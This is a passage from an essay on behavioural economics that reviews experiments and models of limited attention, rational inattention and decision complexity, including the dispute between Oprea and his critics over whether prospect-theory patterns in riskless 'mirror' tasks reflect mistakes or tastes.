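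Half of the participants faced a small change first and the other half a large one. For someone who had been at the best number, ignoring the small change cost about £0.37 and ignoring the large one about £1.55. If people were weighing the effort of attention against its value, more should have ignored the small change than the large one. In the complex group, 6 percent ignored the small change and 11 percent the large one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

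This counts against careful weighing, but only about 17 people ignored the first change, so the test could have missed a real effect of size. Careful weighing is also difficult in principle, because a person can't know how much a new rule matters without reading it. She may have to decide whether to read it based on what new rules usually cost her.

### When most people are right to keep it simple

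People may judge better after trying both options. In *Behavioral Limits to Complete Markets*, Magnani and Wang (2025) had 480 people invest in a fuller market and a simpler one, then asked which they wanted for a third round.

Both markets had 16 equally likely outcomes. The fuller market had a separate security for each outcome, while the simpler one had two securities that each paid out in eight outcomes. The fuller market allowed every combination of payoffs that the simpler one did, so someone who found the calculations effortless would have no reason to prefer the simpler market. But only 23 to 32 percent of participants chose the fuller one, depending on the version of the experiment, excluding people who did badly on a quiz about the instructions.

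In some versions, Magnani and Wang paid participants by a formula instead of picking one outcome at random. The screen showed what the formula would pay as participants adjusted their investments, so they faced no risk and had no reason to fear regretting how much they took. They still mostly chose the simpler market. The table shows how the typical participant did under this formula.

| | Simpler market | Fuller market |
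|---|---|---|
| Highest possible payoff | 288 cents | 412 cents |
| Median shortfall | 81 cents | 205 cents |
| Median payoff | 207 cents | 207 cents |
| Median time | 59 seconds | 155 seconds |

A participant could also earn 207 cents by buying the same amount of every security. The typical participant therefore did no better in the fuller market than someone who ignored the prices. She also spent more than twice as long on the fuller market, so the simpler one was the better choice for her.

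Participants who chose the fuller market had some reason to, since their median shortfall in it was 197 cents, compared with 205 cents for those who chose the simpler market. Participants were about three percentage points less likely to choose the fuller market for every ten cents more they fell short in it than in the simpler one. Participants seem to have learned something from doing both tasks, and Magnani and Wang also reminded them how long each had taken.

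The stakes were tiny, however. Only one participant in four received a bonus, for one task picked at random, so even perfect play in the fuller market would have added about 17 cents to a typical participant's expected pay. Someone investing her savings would have more reason to learn to use the fuller market.

Magnani and Wang gave some participants a button that showed example portfolios. With it, they could have avoided much of the work without settling for the simpler market. One example was ideal for an investor slightly more cautious than the formula implied, and choosing it would probably have paid much more than buying equal amounts of everything. But the median shortfall in the fuller market was still 202 cents, and the share who chose that market rose only from 26 to 32 percent across all versions, a rise that could be due to chance.

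## How limited attention turns into error when a rule is followed

A person who decides to use a complex rule still has to notice when its condition holds. A patient told to come back if her rash spreads knows what to do, but she may look at her arm and misjudge whether the rash has spread. How often she makes this mistake depends partly on how closely she looks. Davies formalizes this in a short model.

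### Misreading the condition

Suppose half of all patients with this rash need treatment, and going back to the doctor is a waste of time for the rest. The simple rule, "come back", is then right half the time. The complex rule is "come back only if the rash spreads". Spreading is an informative sign of who needs treatment if the doctor is competent, and is unrelated to it otherwise. The patient can't tell whether the doctor is competent, and puts probability π on the sign being informative.

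How informative the condition is depends on σ, its covariance with the right action. Suppose half of all rashes spread and half of all patients need treatment. If the two were unrelated, a quarter of patients would have a spreading rash and need treatment, and σ is the amount by which the actual share exceeds that quarter. With σ = 0.2, 45 percent of patients have a spreading rash and need treatment, and another 45 percent have neither. Someone who perfectly follows the rule of treating only spreading rashes is then right 90 percent of the time. The general formula for this accuracy is 0.5 + 2σ.

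Now suppose she misreads the rash with probability ε. When she does, she takes the opposite action to the one the rule prescribes, and is right with probability 0.5 − 2σ. Overall she is right with probability

(1 − ε)(0.5 + 2σ) + ε(0.5 − 2σ) = 0.5 + 2σ(1 − 2ε).

If a person following a rule misreads the signal with probability ε, the covariance between what she sees and what she should do is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Suppose the rule would be right 90 percent of the time if she always read the signal correctly. If she misreads it one time in ten, she is right 82 percent of the time. If she misreads it half the time, she does no better than tossing a coin.

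### How closely to look

Davies then lets her choose ε. A right decision is worth b to her, and looking costs c(0.5 − ε)². Guessing costs nothing, reading the rash perfectly costs c/4, and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Since the sign is informative only with probability π, she maximises

b(0.5 + 2σπ(1 − 2ε)) − c(0.5 − ε)².

Reducing ε a little gains her 4bσπ per unit and costs her 2c(0.5 − ε) per unit. She stops where the two are equal, at

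ε* = 0.5 − 2bσπ/c.

This applies when c is at least 4bσπ. If attention is cheaper than that, she reads the rash perfectly. Putting ε* back into the earlier formula, she is right with probability 0.5 + 8bσ²π/c when the sign is informative, and 0.5 + 8bσ²π²/c on average. (Davies's 2022 draft prints 4 in place of 8 in the first of these, and puts an upper limit on c where the formula needs a lower one.)

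The table takes b = 1, σ = 0.2 and π = 0.5.

| Attention cost c | Misreads | Right if the sign is informative | Right on average | Cost of looking | Net gain over the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 82% | 66% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 40% | 58% | 54% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When attention takes four times as much effort, the patient puts less effort into it in total, because she hardly looks. Her doctor might conclude that she hadn't understood him, although she had and is doing the best she can given the effort looking takes.

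Doubt about the doctor also causes errors. Suppose c is 0.5 but she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that he is competent. She now misreads the rash 30 percent of the time, because she thinks the sign probably means nothing and isn't worth much scrutiny. If he is competent, his advice leads her to the right decision 66 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if she trusted him more.

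### Giving up on the rule

It seems natural that if looking is costly enough, the patient will stop bothering and use the simple rule. In this model she never does. Davies doesn't take this step, but it follows from the same formulas. Compared with the simple rule, the complex one gains her 8b²σ²π²/c in better decisions and costs her 4b²σ²π²/c in attention, which leaves

net gain = 4b²σ²π²/c.

Her gain gets smaller as c rises but is always positive, because the first bit of attention has almost no cost and a quick glance is therefore always worthwhile. (With c below 4bσπ she reads perfectly and gains even more.) This result depends on the shape of the cost. If every unit of accuracy had the same cost, and that cost was above 4bσπ, she wouldn't look at all.

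With a cost like Davies's, limited attention alone explains why people follow a complex rule badly, but not why they drop it. The obvious candidate to explain that is a fixed cost of using the rule at all, however carelessly. Learning the rule and remembering to check are costs of this kind, and Oprea's estimates include one for having any rule to follow.

Suppose the fixed cost in the example above is 0.05. She keeps the complex rule when c is 0.5 and drops it when c is 2. She switches at c = 0.8, where she misreads the rash a quarter of the time. So as the cost of attention rises, her errors increase gradually up to that point, and then she abruptly stops looking. This may help explain why Banovetz and Oprea's participants played more erratically, but didn't turn to simpler rules, when they also had to memorise letters. The extra task may have raised the cost of attention without adding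 much to the fixed cost of a rule.

A simple rule that is right more than half the time has the same effect as a fixed cost. If half of rashes spread and the patient follows the complex rule as before, she does better to drop it once the share of patients who need treatment exceeds 0.5 + 4bσ²π²/c. This threshold is 58 percent when c is 0.5 and only 52 percent when c is 2, so the simple rule can be the better choice even when it is right only slightly more than half the time.

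### Rational inattention

Davies's cost function is convenient for algebra, but there is a larger theory behind the idea. "Rational inattention" means that people choose what to find out, weighing better decisions against the cost of information. Christopher Sims introduced it to economics in 1998 and 2003, using a measure of uncertainty from information theory called entropy:

H = −Σ Pₖ log Pₖ,

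where Pₖ is the probability of each possible state of the world. If the rash is equally likely to have spread or not, H is log 2, or about 0.69. If the patient is sure, H is 0. In the version that economists now mostly use, information costs λ times the amount by which she expects it to reduce H.

This has a neat consequence, which Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out. Someone who chooses her information optimally will pick option i with probability

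e^((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ e^((vⱼ + αⱼ)/λ),

where vᵢ is what the option actually pays and αᵢ reflects how good it looked beforehand. If all the options looked equally good, the α's cancel and what remains is the logit formula, which economists had long used to describe choices with errors in them.

In the rash example with even odds, obeying the rule is right 70 percent of the time on average, and disobeying it is right 30 percent of the time. With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, she takes the action the rule calls for with probability e^3.5/(e^3.5 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.88, so she misreads the rash about 12 percent of the time. If λ is 0.4, she misreads it 27 percent of the time. When the odds are even, she never completely stops looking at the rash, as in Davies's model.

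The α's matter when the odds are uneven. Suppose nine rashes in ten spread. If her closest look would leave a patient only 88 percent sure, she gains nothing by looking, because she is already 90 percent sure that her rash will spread. This is another form of the head start described earlier. She goes back to the doctor whatever her arm looks like, so an outsider would think she was following the simple rule.

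### Paying people to look harder

The theory would be untestable if every pattern of mistakes were optimal for some cost of attention. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) developed a test that a person's choices can fail whatever the cost function is. Her choices must be the best ones given what she seems to know, and swapping the attention she gave to different problems must not raise her total payoff. If she looks more closely when less is at stake, she fails the second condition, and no cost of attention can explain her choices.

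In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) applied the test to students who looked at 100 red and blue balls on a screen. In one experiment, 52 students had to say whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was worth a one percent chance of winning $40. Each student answered 50 questions at each reward level.

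| Points for a correct answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 95 | 75% |

Accuracy rose with the reward, and 81 percent of the students showed no significant violation of either part of the test. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the test is easy to pass in this setting, since a student only has to do no worse than chance and not become less accurate as the reward rises.

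In another, more surprising experiment by Dean and Neligh, students could choose option A, which always paid 50 points, or option B, which paid slightly less than A if 49 balls were red and slightly more if 51 were. Counting was hardly worth the trouble, and most took A. Dean and Neligh then made counting worthwhile by adding option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. Students who counted to see whether they should choose C learned that B was the best option if they found 51 red balls. When 51 balls were red, the share choosing B rose from 28 to 56 percent after C was added.

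If people's attention were fixed, adding C could only have reduced how often they chose A and B. The experiment had just 28 participants, but the effect is large and it is hard to think of another explanation.

### Cost functions that don't fit

Both cost functions overpredict how much accuracy improves with the reward. Under Davies's quadratic cost, accuracy above chance should rise in proportion to the reward. Students were 17 percentage points above chance when a correct answer earned 5 points, so they should have been perfect at 15. The entropy cost does little better, predicting more than 99 percent correct at 40 points, where students got 71 percent.

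Dean and Neligh also found this slow response to pay in individual students. When they compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels, it rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts in 66 cases and faster in 8. The individual comparisons matter because a group that mixes people who always count with people who never do will also respond slowly to pay on average.

Davies's formula would match the averages only with an exponent between 8 and 9, instead of 2. A rough look would then take almost no effort and a careful one a great deal. This changes the numbers in the rash example but not the point about fixed costs, because a first glance still takes very little effort.

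Some students seemed to ignore the balls altogether. When Dean and Neligh fitted several models to each person, 29 percent of those in the reward experiment were best described as gathering no information. Neither Davies's cost nor the entropy cost allows for this at even odds, so the behavior looks like the result of a fixed cost. A very high ordinary cost could also explain it, because 50 answers at each level are too few to distinguish someone who is right 52 percent of the time from someone who is guessing.

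Another problem with the entropy cost is that it treats all states with the same payoffs alike. This implies that a student who has to say whether there are more than 50 red balls will make as many mistakes with 60 as with 51. In the experiment that tested this, students made far fewer mistakes with 60, and each ball further from the threshold raised accuracy by about three percentage points. A single ε for a rule is a simplification for the same reason. The patient will rarely miss a rash that has doubled in size, and most of her errors will be about rashes that have barely changed.

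Dean and Neligh also varied the odds, telling students that one answer was correct 60, 75 or 85 percent of the time. They used each student's accuracy at even odds to work out when that student should stop looking and always give the likelier answer. Only about 30 percent of those who should have stopped did so, compared with at most 13 percent of those who should have kept looking. People's attention changes in the direction the theory predicts, but much less sharply.

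### Errors that pay can't reduce

Sims's 2003 model assumed that a person has a fixed capacity for attention, which they can direct at different things but not increase. If that were right, paying people more for accuracy wouldn't make them more accurate when there is only one thing to look at. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) checked this prediction with data from Dean and Neligh and two other studies.

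The assumption that people have a fixed capacity for attention failed in most of the tasks. In one, people looked at 24 polygons and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. They were right 63 percent of the time when a correct answer earned one point and 69 percent when it earned 16. Larger rewards also improved accuracy when people had to work out how many dots were on a screen.

But higher pay made almost no difference when people judged the size of an angle. Someone unsure whether there are 40 dots or 41 can count again, whereas staring longer at an angle doesn't help much. Pay also made less difference in the harder versions of the polygon task than in the easier ones. So whether an error is a choice depends on the task. The patient can choose to check her arm twice a day, but if she has no record of how it looked yesterday, the extra effort may not help.

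Even when people can choose how much attention to give a task, they may not choose well. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked people what they would pay to make a task less demanding. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own attention costs. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily fix this. Real people seem to have only a rough idea of c, which Davies's patient knows exactly.

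### Seeing the facts and not knowing what to do

Even a person who observes every relevant fact can be unsure what to do. Enke and Graeber (2023) studied this in *Cognitive Uncertainty* with more than 3,000 online participants. In one task, people said how much a lottery ticket was worth to them, for example a 90 percent chance of $20. They then said how certain they were that its true value to them lay within 50 cents of their answer. "Cognitive uncertainty" is the probability a person assigns to her best decision lying outside such a range around the one she made.

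Participants expressed some doubt about more than 80 percent of their lottery decisions and more than 90 percent of their answers in tasks where they updated a probability in light of new evidence.

In Enke and Graeber's model, thinking about a problem gives a person a noisy idea of the right answer. She combines it with a default, the answer she would have given without thinking:

decision = m × (noisy idea) + (1 − m) × default,

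where the weight m is smaller when the idea is noisier. Suppose her default is 50 percent of the prize and m is 0.6. If she cares only about average winnings, a ticket with a 90 percent chance is worth 90 percent of the prize, but on average she says 74. For a ticket with a 10 percent chance she says 26. The true values are 80 points apart and her answers only 48.

Misreading a rule's condition also makes behaviour vary less with the facts than it should. A patient whose rule is to go back if her rash spreads will, if she reads it perfectly, go back every time it spreads and never when it doesn't. If she misreads it one time in ten, she goes back 90 percent of the time when it spreads and 10 percent when it doesn't. The gap falls from 100 percentage points to 80, as the factor 1 − 2ε in Davies's formula implies.

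People who were more uncertain gave flatter answers. When people reported no uncertainty, the typical lottery valuation was close to what the odds implied. Enke and Graeber made some of the problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as sums to work out or by adding another stage to the lottery. This raised uncertainty and flattened the answers further. It is better evidence than the correlation across people because the experimenters changed the difficulty themselves.

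People can arrive at flat answers in more than one way. Someone who deliberately stays near a safe middle value will produce the same average as someone who thinks hard 60 percent of the time and otherwise answers at random. Enke and Graeber accept both interpretations. They warn that their question can't show where the noise comes from, which could be poor arithmetic, bad memory or not knowing one's own preferences.

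In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern across economics in 31 experiments with 8,200 participants, on decisions such as how much to save at a given interest rate, how hard to work for a given wage and how to vote. In 93 percent of the experiments, people responded less to the facts when they were less certain. As uncertainty rose from 0 to 50 percent, the response fell by a third on average. In the eight experiments with a known right answer, people responded too little.

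Most people found some versions of a problem easy. For example, nobody needs to think about how hard to work for a wage of zero, and a wage just above zero is nearly as clear. Near such points, people had little uncertainty and responded strongly. Further away, their uncertainty rose and their responses weakened. This pattern appears when comparing problems instead of people, so differences in participants' ability or interest can't fully explain it.

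Raising the stakes tenfold made no meaningful difference to uncertainty or to how strongly people responded. This could mean that most of the error was beyond their control, since we would expect people who were saving effort to think harder for ten times the money. It could also mean that getting beyond a rough level of accuracy takes a lot of effort. Dean and Neligh's students gained only eight percentage points in accuracy from a nineteenfold increase in pay, in a task where anyone could get the right answer by counting. I can't rule out either explanation from this evidence.

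Each of these experiments changed one fact that people were bound to notice. In ordinary life, people may overlook such a change or react too strongly to something irrelevant, and the results don't cover either case.

### Complexity as the productivity of thinking

In most of this work, researchers decide for themselves which problems are complex. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, tried to derive it. They treat thinking as a kind of factory, where mental effort goes in and better decisions come out. If L is effort and C is the complexity of the problem, the share of the possible gain that a person achieves is

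Q = (L/C)^(1 − a), up to a maximum of 1,

where a, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to effort fall. With C = 100 and a = ¾, getting a problem completely right takes 100 units of effort, but 25 units are enough to get it about 70 percent right and 6 to get it half right. It makes sense for people to stop well short of perfection, much as Simon's house seller did.

C itself depends on the parts of the problem. Each part has a share s in determining the best action and its own complexity c, and Gabaix and Graeber show that if a person divides her effort sensibly among them,

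C = (Σ sᵢ^(1/a) × cᵢ^((a−1)/a))^(a/(a−1)).

The table works this out for a = ¾ when each part has a complexity of 100.

| Parts of the problem | Overall complexity | Share of the possible gain from 25 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 71% |
| Two, with shares of 90% and 10% | 130 | 66% |
| Two, with equal shares | 200 | 59% |

Adding a second part to a problem makes it only slightly harder if that part is minor, because a person can concentrate on the main part. A count of states or conditions does not reflect this. If a doctor tells a patient to watch for a spreading rash and, much less importantly, for itching, the number of conditions doubles, but the patient can neglect the itching with little harm.

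Gabaix and Graeber tested the theory on decisions about how much to spend now and how much later. They asked participants which of two problems was harder, and put the answers on a common scale by including easy and hard sums among the comparisons. Participants rated problems as harder when the theory classed them as more complex. They also made larger errors on these problems, took longer and responded less to the numbers. Gabaix and Graeber call the experiment a proof of concept, and it covers only one type of decision.

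The theory also assumes that people understand the problem correctly and only have trouble working out the answer. Gabaix and Graeber do not model people who misunderstand the problem because of faulty intuitions.

### Chosen errors and misunderstandings

That gap matters because a misunderstanding can look just like inattention. Suppose the doctor gives 100 patients a leaflet that says to come back "if it progresses". Eighty take this to mean spreading, and read their rashes perfectly. The other 20 think it means itching, which is unrelated to spreading, so they do what the doctor intended half the time, by luck. Across all 100 patients, the rate is 90 percent. It would be the same if everyone had understood the leaflet but misread her rash one time in ten.

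The two groups need different remedies. Patients who aren't looking closely will look harder if they learn that the rash could be dangerous, since that raises b, but the same warning will make the 20 who are watching for itching watch more carefully for itching. A leaflet that says "if it grows past the line we drew" helps those 20 at once. It also helps the others, because the line makes the rash easier to judge as well as the instruction easier to understand. A better test would change the wording without making the rash easier to judge.

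Looking at one person's decisions over time can also help distinguish random misreading from a wrong idea. Someone who misreads at random will make occasional errors, mostly in close cases, while someone with the wrong idea will repeat the same error, even when the rash has obviously spread.

People who don't respond to pay aren't necessarily confused. Participants in the angle task presumably knew what an angle was but couldn't judge it any better. Asking people how certain they are doesn't settle the matter either. A patient who is sure that "progresses" means itching will report no uncertainty, while one who has understood the leaflet but knows she hasn't looked properly may report a lot.

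To guard against confusion, experimenters usually test whether participants have understood the instructions, as Banovetz and Oprea did with their quiz. Researchers still dispute the role of confused participants in experiments on choices between gambles.

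## Whether complexity explains odd choices between gambles

To find a gamble's expected payoff, a person multiplies each prize by its probability and adds up the results. A 10 percent chance of $25, with nothing otherwise, has an expected payoff of $2.50. Choosing the option with the highest expected payoff takes effort, and people may use an easier rule instead. If so, some well-known oddities in how people treat gambles could come mostly from the effort of valuing them rather than from how people feel about risk.

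### The fourfold pattern and loss aversion

One of these oddities is the fourfold pattern, in which people's apparent attitude to risk depends on how likely the outcome is and whether it is a gain or a loss.

| Gamble | Expected payoff | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | Values it at more than $2.50 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | Values it at less than $22.50 |
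| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | Would pay more than $2.50 to escape it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | Would rather gamble than pay $22.50 to escape it |

Loss aversion is a tendency to give losses more weight than gains. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that loses $10 on tails unless heads pays at least $18, although she would make money on average if heads paid anything above $10.

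In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which they built around patterns like these. In their theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones were smaller. Economists call this probability weighting.

### Taking the risk out of a gamble

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the odd patterns in choices between gambles also appear without risk. He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. For a 10 percent chance of $25, ten boxes held $25 and the rest were empty. In the ordinary version, the computer opened one box at random and paid the participant what was inside. In the version Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror", it opened every box and paid the total divided by 100. The mirror of this gamble always pays $2.50, so participants should value it at $2.50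 whatever their attitude to risk.

Participants valued the boxes by working down a list. Each row offered a choice between the boxes and a guaranteed payment, which rose by $1 per row. Someone who chose the boxes over payments up to $5 and took the money from $6 on valued the boxes at about $5.50. If the boxes were a mirror, that person had turned down a guaranteed $5 to get $2.50.

To measure loss aversion, Oprea offered a choice between nothing and a set of boxes, half containing a loss of $10 and half containing a gain that increased with each row of the list. When the gain is $16, the mirror pays the average of the boxes, a certain $3, so a person who refuses it gives up $3.

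The main sample was 184 people recruited through Prolific in April 2023. Each valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. For all 12 pairs, the median difference between a person's answers to the gamble and its mirror was zero. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 80 percent as strong.

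If the patterns came only from tastes for risk, people should show them in gambles but not in mirrors. Only 14 percent of participants did. Another 82 percent showed the patterns in mirrors, and most of this group showed them no more strongly in gambles. People who showed the patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in gambles, with a correlation of 0.62.

Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to cause the odd choices. Oprea gave 90 other people sets of four boxes instead of 100, which made the sums much easier, and the results hardly changed. He suggests that people first decide whether to work out a value carefully or go by a rough impression, and that many choose the impression because setting up the problem is tiresome. The effort of setting up is much like the fixed cost of using a rule at all, which appeared in the prices people put on letter-typing rules.

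The fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions among 113 students who could earn five times as much. It was also weaker in mirrors relative to gambles, at 82 percent, and loss aversion fell to 54 percent.

Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because gambles are hard to value, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as people's true wishes. He claims that valuations of gambles are unlikely to reveal tastes for risk reliably, not that such tastes don't exist.

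### Did participants know there was no risk?

In February 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the experiment had confused its participants. Simonsohn described their critique on Data Colada, a blog about research methods.

Before each set of tasks, Oprea asked participants four questions about 100 boxes, of which 50 held $16 and 50 were empty. In one, they had to give the chance that $16 would be added to their earnings. The correct answer was 50 percent for the gamble and zero for the mirror, which always paid $8. Across all versions of the experiment, 75 percent of participants got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25 percent, the median valuation of each mirror was close to what it paid, while the median valuations of gambles still followed prospect theory.

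Banki and his co-authors also looked for valuations that make no sense under any theory, such as putting a higher value on a 10 percent chance of $25 than on a 90 percent chance. They found such valuations in 21 percent of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Even among people who answered every question correctly, the rate was 12.4 percent, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

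In their view, some people mistook the mirrors for gambles and others answered carelessly. Careless answers alone are enough to produce the fourfold pattern, because random answers between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is far too high for a 10 percent chance of $25 and far too low for a 90 percent chance.

Oprea replied within weeks in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*. He explains that the questions were meant to teach people the payment rule, and that participants had to correct each mistake before going on. Mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half over the course of the questions. Only 10 percent of participants consistently answered as if they had mistaken a mirror for a gamble.

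He thinks wrong answers mostly came from people who were unwilling to make an effort. People with more wrong answers showed stronger patterns in gambles as well as in mirrors. If they had only mistaken the mirrors for gambles, they should have valued actual gambles the same way as everyone else.

Oprea also showed that the pattern survives among the 25 percent who made no mistakes when the mean is used instead of the median. Their average valuations of mirrors differed from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten tasks that measured the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. About three-quarters of their individual valuation errors were also in that direction, and the correlation between mirrors and gambles was about as strong as before.

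### Why the mean and the median disagree

Both sides can be right about the same data. Suppose 80 out of 100 people work out what a mirror pays and the other 20 give random answers between $0 and $25.

| Mirror | True value | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $20.50 |

The fourfold pattern for gains appears in the means but not in the medians. A minority who make large errors move the mean, while the median could stay the same even if nearly half the sample made such errors.

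Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic because a small change would have moved it in his chart, which pooled all the answers. In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) replied that he and his co-authors had taken a separate median for each gamble. When he redrew the sample at random 150 times, most of the medians for mirrors never changed. He also noted that only about 3 percent of people gave a value near the mean for the mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25, so the mean describes almost nobody. But he came to think that the share of people who behave as a theory predicts is more informative than either statistic. In the example above, this would mean reporting that 80 people were right and 20 were not.

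Dropping people who made mistakes removes those who thought a mirror was a gamble, as intended. But it also removes those who understood the rule and didn't make the effort to apply it, who are the people Oprea's theory is about. The people left are mostly careful, and the effort of valuing a gamble may matter least to them. Keeping everyone, however, mixes those who misunderstood the rule with those who didn't apply it.

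Still, most of the careful people valued mirrors correctly but followed prospect theory when there was real risk, so carelessness is a poor explanation of what they did with gambles. Oprea could answer that gambles are harder than mirrors. Once someone has calculated that a mirror pays $2.50, she is finished, but with a gamble she must still decide how much she minds the risk. This is possible, but mirrors can't be used to test it because they don't require that decision.

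The correlation between people's answers on mirrors and on gambles is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who answer carelessly will do so on both. This produces a correlation even if careful people treat the two quite differently.

Both sides accept that careless answers can look like prospect theory. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says he designed the mirrors to measure exactly what his critics call measurement error. The two sides disagree about how much of this error there was in the decades of earlier experiments. I find the critics more convincing, because a sample in which 21 percent of people gave senseless valuations is a poor guide to studies in which about 3 percent did. Oprea has put off a full answer on that comparison.

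New experiments in which people choose between just two options, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $25, could settle the matter. Careless answers then pull the results towards an even split and can't create the fourfold pattern. The two early attempts had different results. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices with mirrors as with gambles, and few of them gave senseless answers. Wu, one of the critics, found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the risk was real, but found no such difference with mirrors.

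### Whether a shared mistake refutes prospect theory

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, the decision theorist Peter Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but objects to what people concluded from it. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky never said the patterns were rational. In 1979 they wrote that these departures from standard theory must have unacceptable consequences. They also did not think the patterns were confined to risk, and derived them from general principles of perception, such as the way people judge temperature by comparison with what they are used to.

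If prospect theory describes general habits of judgment, finding the same habits in riskless tasks supports it. Wakker compares the opposing argument to saying that people aren't human because they share most of their genes with apes.

Part of the trouble is the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people choose, mistakes included, but Oprea explains in a footnote that he uses it only for what is truly best for a person by her own standards. His claim that the patterns don't reflect preferences therefore means that they are mistakes, though to a reader who assumes the usual meaning it sounds as though prospect theory had failed to describe behaviour. Wakker found that all 35 works then citing the paper did so approvingly, and none of their writers noticed the problem.

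Oprea's summary is close to Wakker's. He says that prospect theory has always had two accepted readings, as a description of tastes or of mental shortcuts, and that his evidence favours shortcuts. Which reading is right matters for advice and policy. If someone refuses a favourable bet because she hates losing, an adviser should respect that, but if she refuses because she never worked out what the bet was worth, the adviser could help by calculating it for her.

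### Telling mistakes from tastes

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked how researchers can tell which of these is happening. They call a person's choice improvable if someone who knew her aims, had the same information and could calculate perfectly would choose differently for her. In several experiments with more than 4,000 people, they tested the method of looking for the same pattern in riskless tasks.

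They studied two other patterns: caution when little money is at stake, and the common ratio effect. In an example of the second, a person prefers $23 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $30. If both chances are divided by five, she must choose between a 20 percent chance of $23 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Under standard theory she should still prefer the $23, but many people switch to the $30.

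The tasks were balanced so that someone who always took the higher average payoff would choose the safe option half the time. The table shows how often people chose the safe option when it was a guaranteed amount stated as a plain number. In the riskless version, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula, so "safe" there means the option that required no calculation.

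| Conditions | Real gambles | Riskless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Described the options only after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| The same, but thought a riskless task was risky | – | 71% |
| The same, and saw that there was no risk | – | 53% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
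| Oprea's format, no mistakes in the quiz | 81% | 49% |

The researchers' interventions made little difference to how cautious people were in real gambles. In the riskless versions, this caution mostly disappeared when people recognised that there was no risk. The common ratio effect showed a similar pattern in the main experiment. When people described each option before choosing, the effect was 23 percentage points in riskless tasks that they mistook for risky ones and 4 points in the other riskless tasks.

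These results also bear on Oprea's reply to his critics. Participants in the main experiment received corrections during training too, but those who had made mistakes about riskless tasks were still more likely to misread such tasks later. People who made quiz mistakes also showed slightly weaker patterns in real gambles, when they should have shown stronger ones if those mistakes just marked people who take shortcuts everywhere.

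This second result is the opposite of what Oprea found in his own data, probably because the type of question was different. Careless answers on a list of prices create the fourfold pattern, while careless choices between two options move the split towards 50 percent and hide any pattern. In both experiments, then, people who made quiz mistakes may well have been careless. But carelessness alone would have left riskless choices at 50 percent, and people who made quiz mistakes in Oprea's format chose the "safe" option 58 percent of the time, so some of them probably did think they were gambling.

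The experiments don't settle the original dispute, because Bernheim and colleagues didn't test the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. In March 2026 they still cited both the critique and Oprea's reply as working papers.

Their results are also compatible with complexity causing many mistakes. In Oprea's format, people took the smaller of two certain amounts 27 percent of the time, even with the reminder, though these errors didn't look much like risk aversion. Choices between real gambles could also contain undetected mistakes, because asking people to describe their options missed about a quarter of the mistakes even in riskless tasks, where there is less to misunderstand.

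### Caution about one's own arithmetic

Complexity can make people cautious even when they understand that nothing is at risk. In another of these experiments, 375 people first calculated any payment shown as a formula and then chose between two options. They got more than 90 percent of the calculations right. When the second option paid more, 93 percent chose it if only the first option's payment was shown as a formula, but 84 percent chose it if only the second option's was. Some people evidently passed up the larger amount because it depended on arithmetic they didn't quite trust. When the first option paid more, the difference was only about one percentage point.

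People find a payment less attractive when they have to calculate it, so complexity does affect their choices. Bernheim and colleagues treat this as a dislike of uncertainty. On that interpretation, the effect doesn't show that similar caution in real gambles is a mistake.

Researchers often look for such doubts by asking people how confident they are, as in the work on cognitive uncertainty. With gambles, the answers can be misleading, because a person can be quite sure that a bet is right for her but unsure that she will win it. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they weren't fully confident, the most common reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. People gave a main reason that suggested a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, for only 22 percent of these choices. This share rose to 38 percent with a more careful question, which asked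 how certain people were that they had made their best decision.

### More noise or a different rule

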